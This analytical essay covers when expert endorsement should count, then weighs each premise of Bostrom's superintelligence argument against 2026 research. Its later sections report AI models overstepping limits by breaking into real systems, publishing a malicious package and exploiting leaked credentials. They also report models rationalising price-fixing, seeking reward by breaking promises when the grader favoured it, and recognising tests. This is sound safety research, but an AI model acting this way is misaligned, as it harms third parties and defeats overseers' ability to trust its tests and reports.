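truth → argument → expert belief

True claims tend to have good arguments, and good arguments tend to persuade experts. We can therefore reason backwards from an expert's belief to a good argument, and from there to the truth. But if we already know how good the argument is, the expert's belief adds nothing:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

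Musk's tweet gave readers some reason to think a good argument might exist, but it would add nothing for a reader who already knew exactly how good Bostrom's argument was.

In a companion essay, *Hug the Query*, Yudkowsky advises people to look for evidence as close to the question as they can get. His example is the Wright brothers' claim that their plane would fly. If we compare credentials, the physicist Lord Kelvin far outranks two bicycle mechanics. If we can follow the brothers' calculations and then ask Kelvin for his (Yudkowsky suspects he had none), his eminence matters much less. If we watch the plane fly, we hardly need the calculations either.

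Yudkowsky applies the same advice to a speaker's rationality and biases, which are also only indirect evidence on the question. A reader who can follow Bostrom's reasoning learns little by working out what Musk stood to gain from a warning. In 2014, however, that reasoning was all she had to go on, because nobody had built a superintelligence to observe.

The principle is convenient for Yudkowsky, who is self-taught and has no credentials comparable to a professor's. By his own reasoning, that convenience is not an objection to the principle, because anyone can check the sprinkler example.

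### What the equation leaves out

The equation holds only if the reader knows the whole argument and judges it without error, and if the expert has no other evidence. An early commenter on the essay doubted that these conditions are often met, because people rarely give a full technical case to an audience able to follow it, and the arguments they do give are often a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that people usually trust authority too much even when they can partly judge the arguments. The commenter answered that people sometimes trust it too little. Another comment gave global warming as a case where the advice fails, because so many observations bear on it that an amateur who tries to check them all will do worse than one who tries to choose a trustworthy authority.

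Reading *Superintelligence* doesn't replace whatever Musk learned from Hassabis and as an investor in DeepMind, though most of that probably concerned how fast AI was advancing. Hawking's name adds less, since someone who has read Good and Omohundro already has most of what he could offer.

A commenter on *Hug the Query* asked what entitled Yudkowsky to such a neat causal chain. He replied that it was a first approximation to how experts ought to form their beliefs, and that giving a theory's supporters more authority plainly doesn't make the theory true. He was willing to add other influences:

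truth → argument → expert belief ← noise, bias

Noise and bias make an expert's belief less informative to people who can't assess the argument, but they don't affect the equation. The equation fails only if something besides the argument connects the truth to the expert's belief, as Musk's view of DeepMind from the inside may have done.

Yudkowsky also admits in the essay that nobody can do without authority. A good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and he keeps that advantage even after we have heard the evidence he considered. Some steps in an argument also rest on intuitions that take decades to acquire. Yudkowsky would therefore trust a statement about probability slightly more from E. T. Jaynes, a leading authority on the subject, than from himself. But he has also caught a small error in one of Jaynes's books, and there the algebra settled the matter. These concessions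 are a much stronger reason to trust Stuart Russell than to trust Hawking, Musk or Gates, since Russell was the one likely to know of counterevidence from AI research.

### A reader who can miss things

Even a careful reader never observes how good an argument is. She observes only that she found nothing wrong with it.

Suppose a reader studies 1,000 arguments, half of them sound and half with a decisive flaw. She catches 80 percent of the flawed ones and never rejects a sound one. She therefore finds no flaw in 600 arguments, of which 500 are sound and 100 are flawed. If she finds no flaw in Bostrom's argument, her confidence that it is sound should rise from 50 percent to about 83 percent.

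She then hears that a famous man has endorsed the argument. He catches 20 percent of flaws, regardless of whether she caught them. He would reject 20 of the 100 flawed arguments that got past her, leaving 500 sound arguments out of 580. His endorsement therefore raises her confidence by about 3 points, to 86 percent. If she had heard it before reading the book, it would have raised her confidence by about 6 points.

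A commenter on *Hug the Query* wondered whether Kelvin's opinion stops mattering because the flight screens it off, or merely because we are then almost certain that the plane can fly. The endorsement moves the reader less after she has studied the argument only because she is already more certain. Its likelihood ratio is 1.25 both before and after her reading. If her reading had screened off the endorsement, the ratio would have fallen to 1.

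It does fall to 1 if she would catch every flaw he could. Throughout the table, he would catch 100 of the 500 flawed arguments, and only which 100 changes.

| Which flawed arguments the endorser would catch | Flawed arguments that get past both | Reader's belief after his endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Only ones she catches too | 100 | 83% |
| A fifth of those she catches and a fifth of those she misses | 80 | 86% |
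| Exactly the ones she misses | 0 | 100% |

The last row is unrealistic, but it shows that his endorsement can be worth between 0 and 17 points to her, even though he checks equally well in every row. A physicist who has studied the book will gain little from Hawking's support, but she may gain a good deal from the support of someone who has trained AI systems.

It is also generous to assume that the reader catches 80 percent of the flaws in a book about machines that don't exist. If she shares the three endorsers' blind spot, which hid 70 percent of the possible flaws, her belief should be at most 59 percent after reading. If she thinks she catches 80 percent, she will put it at 83 percent and think she hardly needs anyone else's opinion. But an endorsement from an expert who would catch 100 of the 350 flawed arguments that get past her could raise her belief from 59 percent to 67 percent.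 Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed that people are often bad at telling whether they know enough to follow a technical argument, so this mistake may be common.

She may also reject Bostrom's argument. Suppose she still catches 80 percent of flawed arguments but wrongly rejects 20 percent of sound ones. If she thinks she has found a decisive flaw, she should put the probability that the argument is sound at 20 percent. An endorsement from the man who catches 20 percent of flaws, independently of her, raises that to about 24 percent. This gives her some reason to recheck her objection, but not nearly enough to drop it.

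### Two people with the same evidence

Philosophers have debated a version of this question since the early 2000s, mostly by considering people who disagree despite having the same evidence. *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, a survey of the debate, credits Thomas Kelly with the term "higher-order evidence", which Ballantyne also uses. Kelly explains in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) that if a generally reasonable person believes something on the basis of certain evidence, that is a reason to think the evidence supports it. A step in Bostrom's argument is first-order evidence about superintelligence, and the fact that it persuaded Gates is higher-order evidence about the step.

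Kelly doubted that another person's belief should make any further difference to someone who already had the first-order evidence. If Gates listed his reasons for thinking superintelligence dangerous, he wouldn't include the fact that he thinks so. A reader who adds his belief to her own list therefore seems to count his reasons twice. Kelly made the comparison with an insurer who charges teenagers more because they tend to drive recklessly. If the insurer knew exactly how recklessly a particular teenager drove, the teenager's age would no longer matter. He also imagined a world with the same arguments on both sides of a philosophical puzzle, but where everyone happens to prefer one side. He very much doubted that a student who had studied all the arguments should reach a different conclusion in that world. On this view, a reader who has studied the argument in *Superintelligence* shouldn't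 think better of it because Musk happened to read the book. But Kelly didn't regard the point about double counting as decisive.

Kelly later changed his mind. *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (Kelly 2011) describes a mathematician who, working alone, proves a famous conjecture. The proof is correct, and she is right to be almost certain of it. She then shows it to one colleague after another, and each independently tells her that it contains a mistake. They are wrong, but she can't reasonably stay as confident as she was, because following the evidence correctly doesn't guarantee that we can tell we have done so. If the whole profession's verdict should affect her confidence, the first colleague's should have had some effect too.

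Kelly now thinks that both kinds of evidence count, in proportions that vary from case to case. A genuine proof can outweigh one colleague's doubts. If a friend says that each person's share of a restaurant bill is more than the whole bill, we can ignore him. But a very large number of independent opinions can outweigh almost any argument. The opinions must be independent, as Goldman also held, and Kelly illustrates this with an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Nearly all philosophers of Cohen's generation who trained at Oxford accepted a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while most who trained at Harvard rejected it. Each group's agreement therefore counts for much less than the same number of independent opinions, and the same would be true of a long list of people who took Bostrom's reasoning on trust.

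Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives other people's opinions more weight. He imagines two friends, equally good at judging horse races, who disagree about which horse won. If each were entitled to favour her own verdict every time this happened, after enough races each could conclude that she was the better judge without learning which horses had won. Elga thinks this absurd. He argues that each friend should instead ask how likely each of them was to be right, setting aside her own reasoning about the disputed race. He applies the same rule when an adviser agrees with you. The calculation above follows this rule, since the reader's 83 percent comes from her general ability to catch flaws, not from how convincing she found Bostrom.

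The rule is hard to apply to a subject like AI. Elga's example is two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and much else. Ann can't set all of that aside and still have an opinion of Beth's judgment, so she doesn't regard Beth as an equal on abortion. Likewise, a reader convinced by Bostrom may come to consider Musk a sound judge of AI because Musk agrees with Bostrom. She can't then count that agreement as support for Bostrom.

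Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* explains why agreement can support a conclusion even when both people have the same facts. In his example, he works out in his head that his share of a bill is $43. If an equally reliable friend gets $45, he should become much less confident, and if she also gets $43, he should become more confident. The fact that he himself got $43 gives him no further support, because his answer can't check itself. This seems to be the weak point in the double-counting argument. Gates leaves his own belief off his list because it can't check his reasoning, but it can still check the reader's, provided that Gates worked through the argument himself.

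Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, objects that Elga's view tacitly assumes that once a person has made a judgment, it screens off the evidence behind it. If two equally good judges examine the same evidence and disagree, their verdicts may cancel out, but the evidence is still there and may favour one side. Elga needs the assumption to conclude that the judges should be evenly divided. The assumption is almost the reverse of Yudkowsky's principle, and Weatherson argues that it leads to a regress. If a judgment replaces the evidence, a second judgment based on the first must replace the first, and a third must replace the second, until the person has no evidence left.

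Weatherson also describes a doctor, Helen, who has been on duty for twelve hours and knows that doctors tend to be too cautious by then. She thinks a drug is probably right for her patient, but it could do harm, and further tests would settle whether it is right. If her judgment replaced the medical evidence, she should correct it for excess caution and prescribe the drug at once. Weatherson thinks she should obviously order the tests. This example is less convincing than the regress, because Helen could become more confident in the drug and still have a duty to test first.

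Christensen denies that his view discards the original evidence, since someone who misreads it and then responds correctly to a friend's opinion has still misread it. On both Christensen's and Weatherson's accounts, a reader of *Superintelligence* shouldn't replace Bostrom's reasons with a count of the people who accept them, though Weatherson's argument doesn't show that such a count is worthless.

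### Someone who cannot judge the book

These writers disagree much less about a person who can't assess Bostrom's argument. To her, technical arguments are "just impressive noises", in Yudkowsky's phrase. *Hug the Query* allows people to judge the speaker when they lack the background, time or information to judge the argument, though they should feel that something is missing. Kelly thought even in 2005 that another person's belief could stand in for evidence one doesn't have. Someone who can't assess the argument loses nothing by following Christensen's advice to set aside her own reasoning, because she has none to set aside. Weatherson accepts that a rational, well-informed person's judgment can be evidence for other people.

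Elga says the most about how far to defer to an adviser. He would adopt his local forecaster's probability of rain as his own, but would conclude she had gone mad if she predicted a rain of eggplants. Few advisers deserve complete trust, and the rest deserve trust in proportion to how likely they seemed beforehand to get the question right.

Reading the book may do surprisingly little for someone who would miss most of the flaws in its argument. If she would catch only 10 percent of decisive flaws, finding none should raise her confidence that the argument is sound from 50 percent to 53, however persuasive she found it. Hearing from an endorser who would independently catch 20 percent should then raise it to 58 percent, or to 69 if the endorser would catch half. She would do better to look for an endorser of the second kind than to reread the book.

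Most readers can judge only some steps of the argument. A programmer may know that software is easy to copy and can run on faster machines, so she doesn't need Gates's opinion on those points. But she may have no idea whether a machine's developers could correct its goals once it was smarter than they were. For that she needs someone else's opinion, preferably Russell's rather than Hawking's. She should ask about that step specifically, because someone asked "Is AI dangerous?" may talk about jobs or weapons instead.

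## Judging Bostrom's argument on its merits

A programmer who opens *Superintelligence* to check its reasoning won't find the steps in a list. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, a philosopher's study of one of the steps, notes that Bostrom never formulates the argument carefully. Bostrom writes that "we can begin to see the outlines of an argument" for fearing that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence, and he hedges most of his claims. A reasonable reconstruction has seven premises:

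1. Machines can come to exceed human intelligence in nearly all domains.
2. The transition from roughly human level to far beyond it may be fast.
3. One system may gain a decisive advantage over everybody else.
4. Intelligence does not fix goals, so a very capable machine could have almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis).
5. Most goals give a machine reasons to survive and to gather resources (instrumental convergence).
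6. Goals that would be good for people are hard to specify.
7. Good behaviour during testing may not last.

The conclusion is that unless people take great care, building a superintelligence will probably end in a disaster from which humanity can't recover.

If a machine overtakes people quickly and no rival can check it, the future depends on the machine's goals. Intelligence alone won't make those goals good for people, and people will struggle to specify goals that are, so the machine will probably have different ones. Whatever its goals, it would have reason to take resources that people need and to stop them from interfering. People would have to catch the problem before the machine overtook them, but if it behaved well in tests, they would have no reason to look for a problem.

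Bostrom's argument doesn't prove that a catastrophe is probable, because several of its premises are only claims that something may happen, and from those it follows only that a catastrophe may happen. The claim that one is probable has to rest on how likely the premises are.

### What the argument can do without

The fast transition and the decisive advantage are the easiest premises to drop. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) restates the argument with less emphasis on a sudden leap in ability or on one actor dominating the world. In such a version, many systems at several companies could each seek power for their own ends, and people could lose control to them collectively over years.

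Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, commends such versions but says they have more to prove. A slower transition gives rival projects time to compete and people time to react. Less powerful machines would have to defeat humanity through hacking, money, persuasion and access to weapons. Thorstad points out that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not destroy humanity's future. Acting today is also less urgent if the danger is more distant.

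Bostrom's argument needs the orthogonality thesis only to answer people who hope that a sufficiently clever machine would see what is right and do it. It doesn't need instrumental convergence if the machine's goal harms people directly, as a weapons system's might. But it always needs machines that can outdo people, a reason to expect harmful goals, and a reason people wouldn't correct them in time.

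### How fast, and how far ahead

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. Other critics doubt that general intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could have more of. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on intelligence being a single quantity, because his definition concerns only how well a machine performs across domains.

AI systems in 2026 already carry out long technical projects. In security tests that Anthropic described that September, its Claude models worked alone for 10 to 34 hours at a stretch and broke into real companies' computers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that the abilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Bostrom took seriously the idea of reaching superintelligence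 by copying a human brain into a computer, but the systems that arrived first learned from enormous amounts of human writing.

Bostrom's case for a fast transition rests on a simple formula:

speed of improvement = design effort ÷ recalcitrance

Bostrom uses "recalcitrance" to mean the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. In his example, human effort alone would double a machine's intelligence every 18 months. The machine then starts to work on its own design, contributing as much as people do at first and more as it improves. Each gain also makes the next one easier, so recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months, a sign that the model no longer describes anything real.

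The result depends almost entirely on the assumption about recalcitrance. The top row of the table follows Bostrom's example, and the other two rows change only that assumption.

| What happens to recalcitrance as the machine improves | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| It falls in proportion | 7.5 months | Just under 18 months |
| It stays the same | 10.5 months | About 13 years |
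| It rises in proportion | 15 months | About 2,100 years |

Thorstad thinks Bostrom misreads history in arguing for falling recalcitrance. Bostrom appeals to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and supposes that roughly constant effort doubled machine capacity every 18 months. But by 2014, sustaining Moore's law took eighteen times as much research effort as in 1971. The best chips of 2022 also had 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

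He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easiest fish are caught first, so each later catch takes longer, even for cleverer fishermen. A single bottleneck can also limit overall progress. If engineers could speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but not the last tenth, the whole process would run at most ten times faster.

One of his arguments is weaker than it looks. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains. The survey used Elo ratings for chess and Go, and every 400 Elo points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in those odds, so whether progress looks slow or explosive depends partly on the scale. Bostrom's conclusion also doesn't require a thousandfold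 gain, because a million copies of a machine somewhat better than the best people at everything might be enough.

The best evidence on recalcitrance is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks looking at internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed some 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. The speed estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible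 interpretations.

All three rows of the table start at twice the pace people alone would achieve, which is close to METR's estimate. A doubled pace is therefore compatible with both an explosion in 18 months and two thousand years of slow progress. More importantly, METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). This counts against the bottom row, at least for the coming year, which is as far ahead as Lorica thinks the finding applies. Thorstad's pond might still run low after many more rounds of improvement.

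Experts interpret the trend differently. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, some observers expect fully automated AI research and a rapid acceleration, while others see researchers using AI as they have long used other software. METR's evidence makes a transition over months or a few years considerably more plausible than it was in 2014, but it does little to show whether one could happen within hours or days, which Bostrom also thought possible.

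A decisive advantage depends heavily on how fast the machines improve. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, six months behind. In the top row of the table, when the leader's machine has improved a thousandfold, the rival's has improved less than fourfold. In the middle row, the rival's has improved almost eight hundredfold by that point, so the rival could still compete.

Bostrom allowed that a single programmer with one clever insight might start the intelligence explosion. In 2026, several large companies were building the most capable systems, with thousands of staff and enormous data centres, and each was watching the others. Anthropic said its redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which implies that its rivals were close enough to use it. Nothing in METR's wide range of estimates shows one company taking a permanent lead. The premise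 that one project would do so is the least well supported of the seven, and Carlsmith was right to give it less weight.

### What a clever machine would want

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a mind of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any ultimate aim. Müller and Cannon (2021) object in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that his argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. He means general intelligence, like that of humans but greater, when he says that a superintelligence would escape human control, but instrumental intelligence, skill at finding means to a given end, when he says that intelligence can serve any goal. If the sense changes between premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

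In their view, using "intelligence" in only one sense throughout the argument doesn't help. People can reflect on their goals, and someone brought up to count grains of sand might come to see that as a waste of a life. A machine with general intelligence ought to be able to reflect on its goals too. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might be like a chess program, which plays better than any human but has no information about the world beyond the board. It is hard to see how such a machine could escape anyone's control.

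The reply is that an agent can reflect on a goal without giving it up. People judge their goals by other things they care about, and a machine that cared only about paperclips might reflect at length, understand every human theory of ethics and go on making paperclips. Müller and Cannon answer, correctly, that people sometimes revise their goals. But the thesis is only that a clever agent could keep a bad goal, and many clever people have kept bad goals, which is evidence for it. A machine could also be dangerous without reflecting on anything, if its skill at finding means to a goal extended from chess to people and computers.

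*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, a paper from August 2026, makes the more practical objection that the paperclip scenario is highly unrealistic because it assumes, as classical decision theory does, that intelligence and values are absolutely separate. If the two develop together in real systems, the mere possibility of a brilliant paperclip-maker is little evidence about the machines that people will build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers for defending the orthogonality thesis as a claim about possibility and then using it as if it showed that hostile AI is likely.

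Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Bostrom's own institute, made a similar point in a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. He argued that engineers don't pick goals at random from all possible goals. We don't expect the next airliner to crash just because most ways of bolting aircraft parts together produce something that can't fly. He also doubted that developers would perfect a machine's abilities first and add its goals afterwards. They work on both together, so a machine with badly wrong goals would often be useless long before it was dangerous.

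Garfinkel's objection seems correct against any argument that infers what is probable directly from what is true of most possible goals. It leaves Bostrom with a true but modest thesis, and his argument then depends on the claim that good goals are hard to specify. The aircraft comparison is also limited, because a developer can't observe a machine's goals the way an engineer can observe whether an aeroplane flies, and has to infer them from what the machine does.

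### Survival and resources

Instrumental convergence is the step that Hawking credited to Omohundro. In his version, Bostrom argues that things such as survival, resources and better technology would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

Gallow accepts that such things would often be useful but denies that agents will therefore pursue them. He writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but that he isn't likely to try to become one because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Or suppose that a superintelligence wants only to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to build better technology or hoard resources would delay the delivery.

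He then tests the thesis by assuming that a machine's desires are random and asking which choices it would probably make. He finds that it would be biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving its own desires, and choosing options that lead to further choices. For example, the machine might see ten prizes, one a day, in a game that ends when it takes one. It takes the first prize only if it likes that one best, so with random desires it waits nine times out of ten.

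None of these biases is a desire to survive. Gallow imagines a machine that chooses between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette, which gives it the same choice again if it survives. The bias towards further choices favours Russian roulette. He concludes that the convergence thesis is "mostly false", and that the grains of truth in it only weakly support Bostrom's conclusion.

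In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that power would help many agents achieve their goals. A stronger claim is that many agents will pursue power. The strongest, which the argument needs, is that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

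The best-known attempt to prove convergence mathematically, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, also works by counting. Suppose a machine can either switch itself off or enter a room where it can choose between two final states. If we shuffle the rewards for the three outcomes at random, being off is best only a third of the time, and even less often if the room has more states. Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind and suggested that such machines would tend to resist being switched off and to accumulate resources.

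Thorstad responds by imagining Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, that a machine can enter but never leave. By the same state-counting argument, most machines would go to Dreamland and stay there. If that is right, engineers have an easy way to make machines safe. If it is absurd, because any sensible machine would treat the states in Dreamland as much alike, then counting states also fails to show that a machine would resist being switched off.

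These objections weaken the claim that nearly every goal leads to a struggle with humanity, but they leave room for a narrower claim. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that the convergence thesis contains an element of truth and predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Most people don't try to take over the world partly because they would fail, and a superintelligence might not. Thorstad replies that most people wouldn't want to rule it anyway. Developers also train machines to finish long and difficult tasks rather than giving them random desires, and money, access and not being interrupted are useful for such tasks.

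Philosophers still disagree about details. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require a machine to preserve its goals, although Gallow found goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that the argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. Experimenters have also begun to treat the thesis as conditional. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses a second model to score a language model's answers for signs of the reasoning the thesis predicts. This method can show how a model writes about power, but not how it would act given the chance.

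In each of Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents, the company had told a Claude model that it was in a simulation without internet access and asked it to find a hidden piece of text, but a mistake had left the connection open. In one, Claude Mythos 5 decided to upload a malicious package to the main public library of software for the Python programming language. It needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it found a free email service and published the package. A computer that installed the package leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

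This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, since nobody had given the model a goal that mentioned money. But it falls far short of Thorstad's strongest claim. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no coordination between models. In some cases models tried to stop the task, which a machine trying to keep itself running wouldn't have done, and one broke into outside systems after finding no way to abort. The incidents make it more likely that capable systems will take what they need for a task, but they don't show whether any of them would need the whole world.

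### Good goals and good behaviour

Thorstad quotes an example from Russell of how a goal can go wrong. A machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives every living person several tumours, because that is the fastest way to test its drugs. Simple systems have made similar mistakes. Researchers rewarded one for having as few unwatered tomatoes in view as possible, and it put a bucket over its head. Another, rewarded for how high the top of a red brick stood, learned to turn the brick on its end instead of stacking it on a blue one.

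Thorstad says these failures occur in systems given a crude formula as their goal, whereas language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, what it would do as a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer, and whether it would consider infecting everybody with tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

Today's systems differ most from Bostrom's examples here, and the difference favours his critics. Nobody has to write down human values in a programming language if a machine can learn them from human writing. But Bostrom anticipated part of this point in 2014, when he wrote that a machine might understand what its programmers had meant and have no motive to do it. A model's answers to questions about tumours show that it understands, but they are weaker evidence of how it would act. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing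 as unethical, then later took part in it in a simulated business and rationalised it.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model does what its developers want or only what it expects will earn a high score. During training, an automatic grader scores a model's work, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model that tries to do what people intend and one that only pursues a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards what people intend, so the researchers had to find a way to distinguish them.

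Researchers took saved versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. They trained the other on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leaders prefer finishing the task. They then gave each copy a programming job that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

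| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version of the model kept its promise nine times in ten when it expected honesty to score well, but just over one time in ten when it expected it not to. More training had made its honesty depend more on the grader. The model often stated this choice in its written reasoning. In programming tests where the documents described a conflict between users and developers and did not mention the grader, the effect of the documents hardly grew with training.

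OpenAI had given these versions no safety training and they weren't the o3 released to the public, so the percentages don't measure how the released model behaves. They are still a reply to Thorstad's point about understanding, because the late version could tell what OpenAI's leaders wanted and acted against it.

They bear even more on whether good behaviour in tests will last. Bostrom called the danger a "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it or switch it off, and stops when they no longer can. This seems to demand a lot of a machine, which has to know when people are testing it, plan far ahead and never slip up. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists a machine's awareness of whether it is in training or in use as a precondition of the risk. Garfinkel would add that if abilities grow gradually,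 the first machines to try deception will be bad at it, and people will catch them and learn from it.

A model that seeks a grader's approval needs no long-term plan to pass its tests. It behaves well because the tests reward good behaviour, and nobody knows what it will do when there is no grader or the grader is easy to fool. Højmark and colleagues also note that more varied tests may not help, because a competent reward-seeker would pass those too. They found that models sometimes recognised a test for reward-seeking and gave the answer they expected the testers to want.

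Anthropic's incidents support both sides. Its pre-release audits had not warned it of misbehaviour this serious. In its first account, in July, the company accepted the models' statements that they had believed they were in a simulation, but by September it thought it had been too trusting. When researchers edited Mythos 5's record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. It also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answer. One of the company's monitoring programs would have missed the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

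Even so, the models did not try to hide what they had done. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other case as bad. It changed its tests, and in a reconstruction of the scenario newer models took harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. This is the gradual learning that Garfinkel hoped for, though the newer models always wrote first, correctly, that they thought the scenario was simulated. Anthropic was also assessing its own work, but it has agreed to let METR investigate independently.

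No current system seems able to carry out Bostrom's whole scenario. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Of the seven premises, the one about testing has gained the most support since 2014. Researchers have now measured a real system whose good behaviour depends on who is evaluating it, which Bostrom had to imagine.

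### Multiplying the premises

If an argument needs all its premises, the probability that they all hold can be much lower than the probability of any one of them. A reader who gives each of Bostrom's seven premises a 90 percent probability gets 48 percent for the whole set. At 80 percent each, the result is 21 percent, and at 60 percent each, it is 3 percent.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each claim in his own version of the argument, assuming the earlier claims were true and using 2070 as the deadline.

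| Claim | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Building powerful AI systems that pursue goals becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some unsafe ones seek power over people in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until all of humanity has lost power | 40% |
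| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. The two 40 percent figures represent the difficulty of building safe systems and how far power-seeking would go, the points Thorstad and Gallow challenge most strongly. Doubling both figures raises the product to 21 percent, and cutting both to 10 percent lowers it to 0.3 percent, so two people who agree on everything else in the table can differ by a factor of more than sixty.

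Multiplying unconditional estimates would be a mistake, because the premises aren't independent. Suppose that a reader gives a 50 percent chance to the claim that good goals are hard to specify, and 50 percent to the claim that tests won't reveal bad ones. Multiplying gives 25 percent for both. But both may depend on whether developers understand what training does to a model. If they do, let each claim have a 10 percent chance, and if they don't, 90 percent. With even odds on their understanding, each claim still has a 50 percent chance overall, but the chance of both is:

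0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41

A fast transition and a decisive advantage go together in the same way, as the example of the rival six months behind shows.

Long lists of premises can also bias the final probability downwards, because people hesitate to give any premise a probability as high as 97 percent. People can also adjust the list to get the result they want, by splitting one premise into three to lower the probability, or by merging premises or omitting one as obvious to raise it.

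Most important, the product is the probability that one particular route leads to disaster, and there are others. Suppose that a reader takes it for granted that machines will surpass people. She gives a 25 percent chance to a fast transition in which one system gains a decisive advantage, and 20 percent to catastrophe if that happens. Bostrom's route then contributes 5 percent. If she also gives an 8 percent chance to catastrophe when the transition is slower or rivals keep pace, her total is:

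0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.08 = 0.11

More than half of her 11 percent comes from cases in which at least one of those two premises, the fast transition and the decisive advantage, is false. Completely refuting the fast transition would lower her estimate only to 8 percent.

### What the three men passed on

The table compares the seven premises with the best-known warnings of 2014 and 2015: Hawking's joint article, BBC interview and Reddit answers; Musk's tweet, Edge comment, and remarks at MIT and Boao; and Gates's Backchannel, Reddit and Boao remarks.

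| Premise | Hawking | Musk | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can exceed human intelligence | Yes, with a reason from physics | Assumed | Yes, with reasons from computing |
| The transition may be fast | Yes, through self-improvement | Only that progress was fast | Yes |
| One system may gain a decisive advantage | Only over people, not over rivals | No | No |
| Intelligence does not fix goals | Yes | No | Touched on |
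| Most goals give reasons to survive and gather resources | Yes, crediting Omohundro | No | Touched on |
| Good goals are hard to specify | No | No | No |
| Good behaviour in testing may not last | No | No | No |

Hawking came closest to giving the whole argument, mostly in his Reddit answers. Gates's "touched on" refers to his one Backchannel remark about resources and conflicting goals. Musk's nuclear analogy at Boao doesn't explain why AI would be hard to contain. All three left out the difficulty of specifying good goals and the unreliability of tests, the two premises to which the experiments and incidents of 2026 are most relevant.
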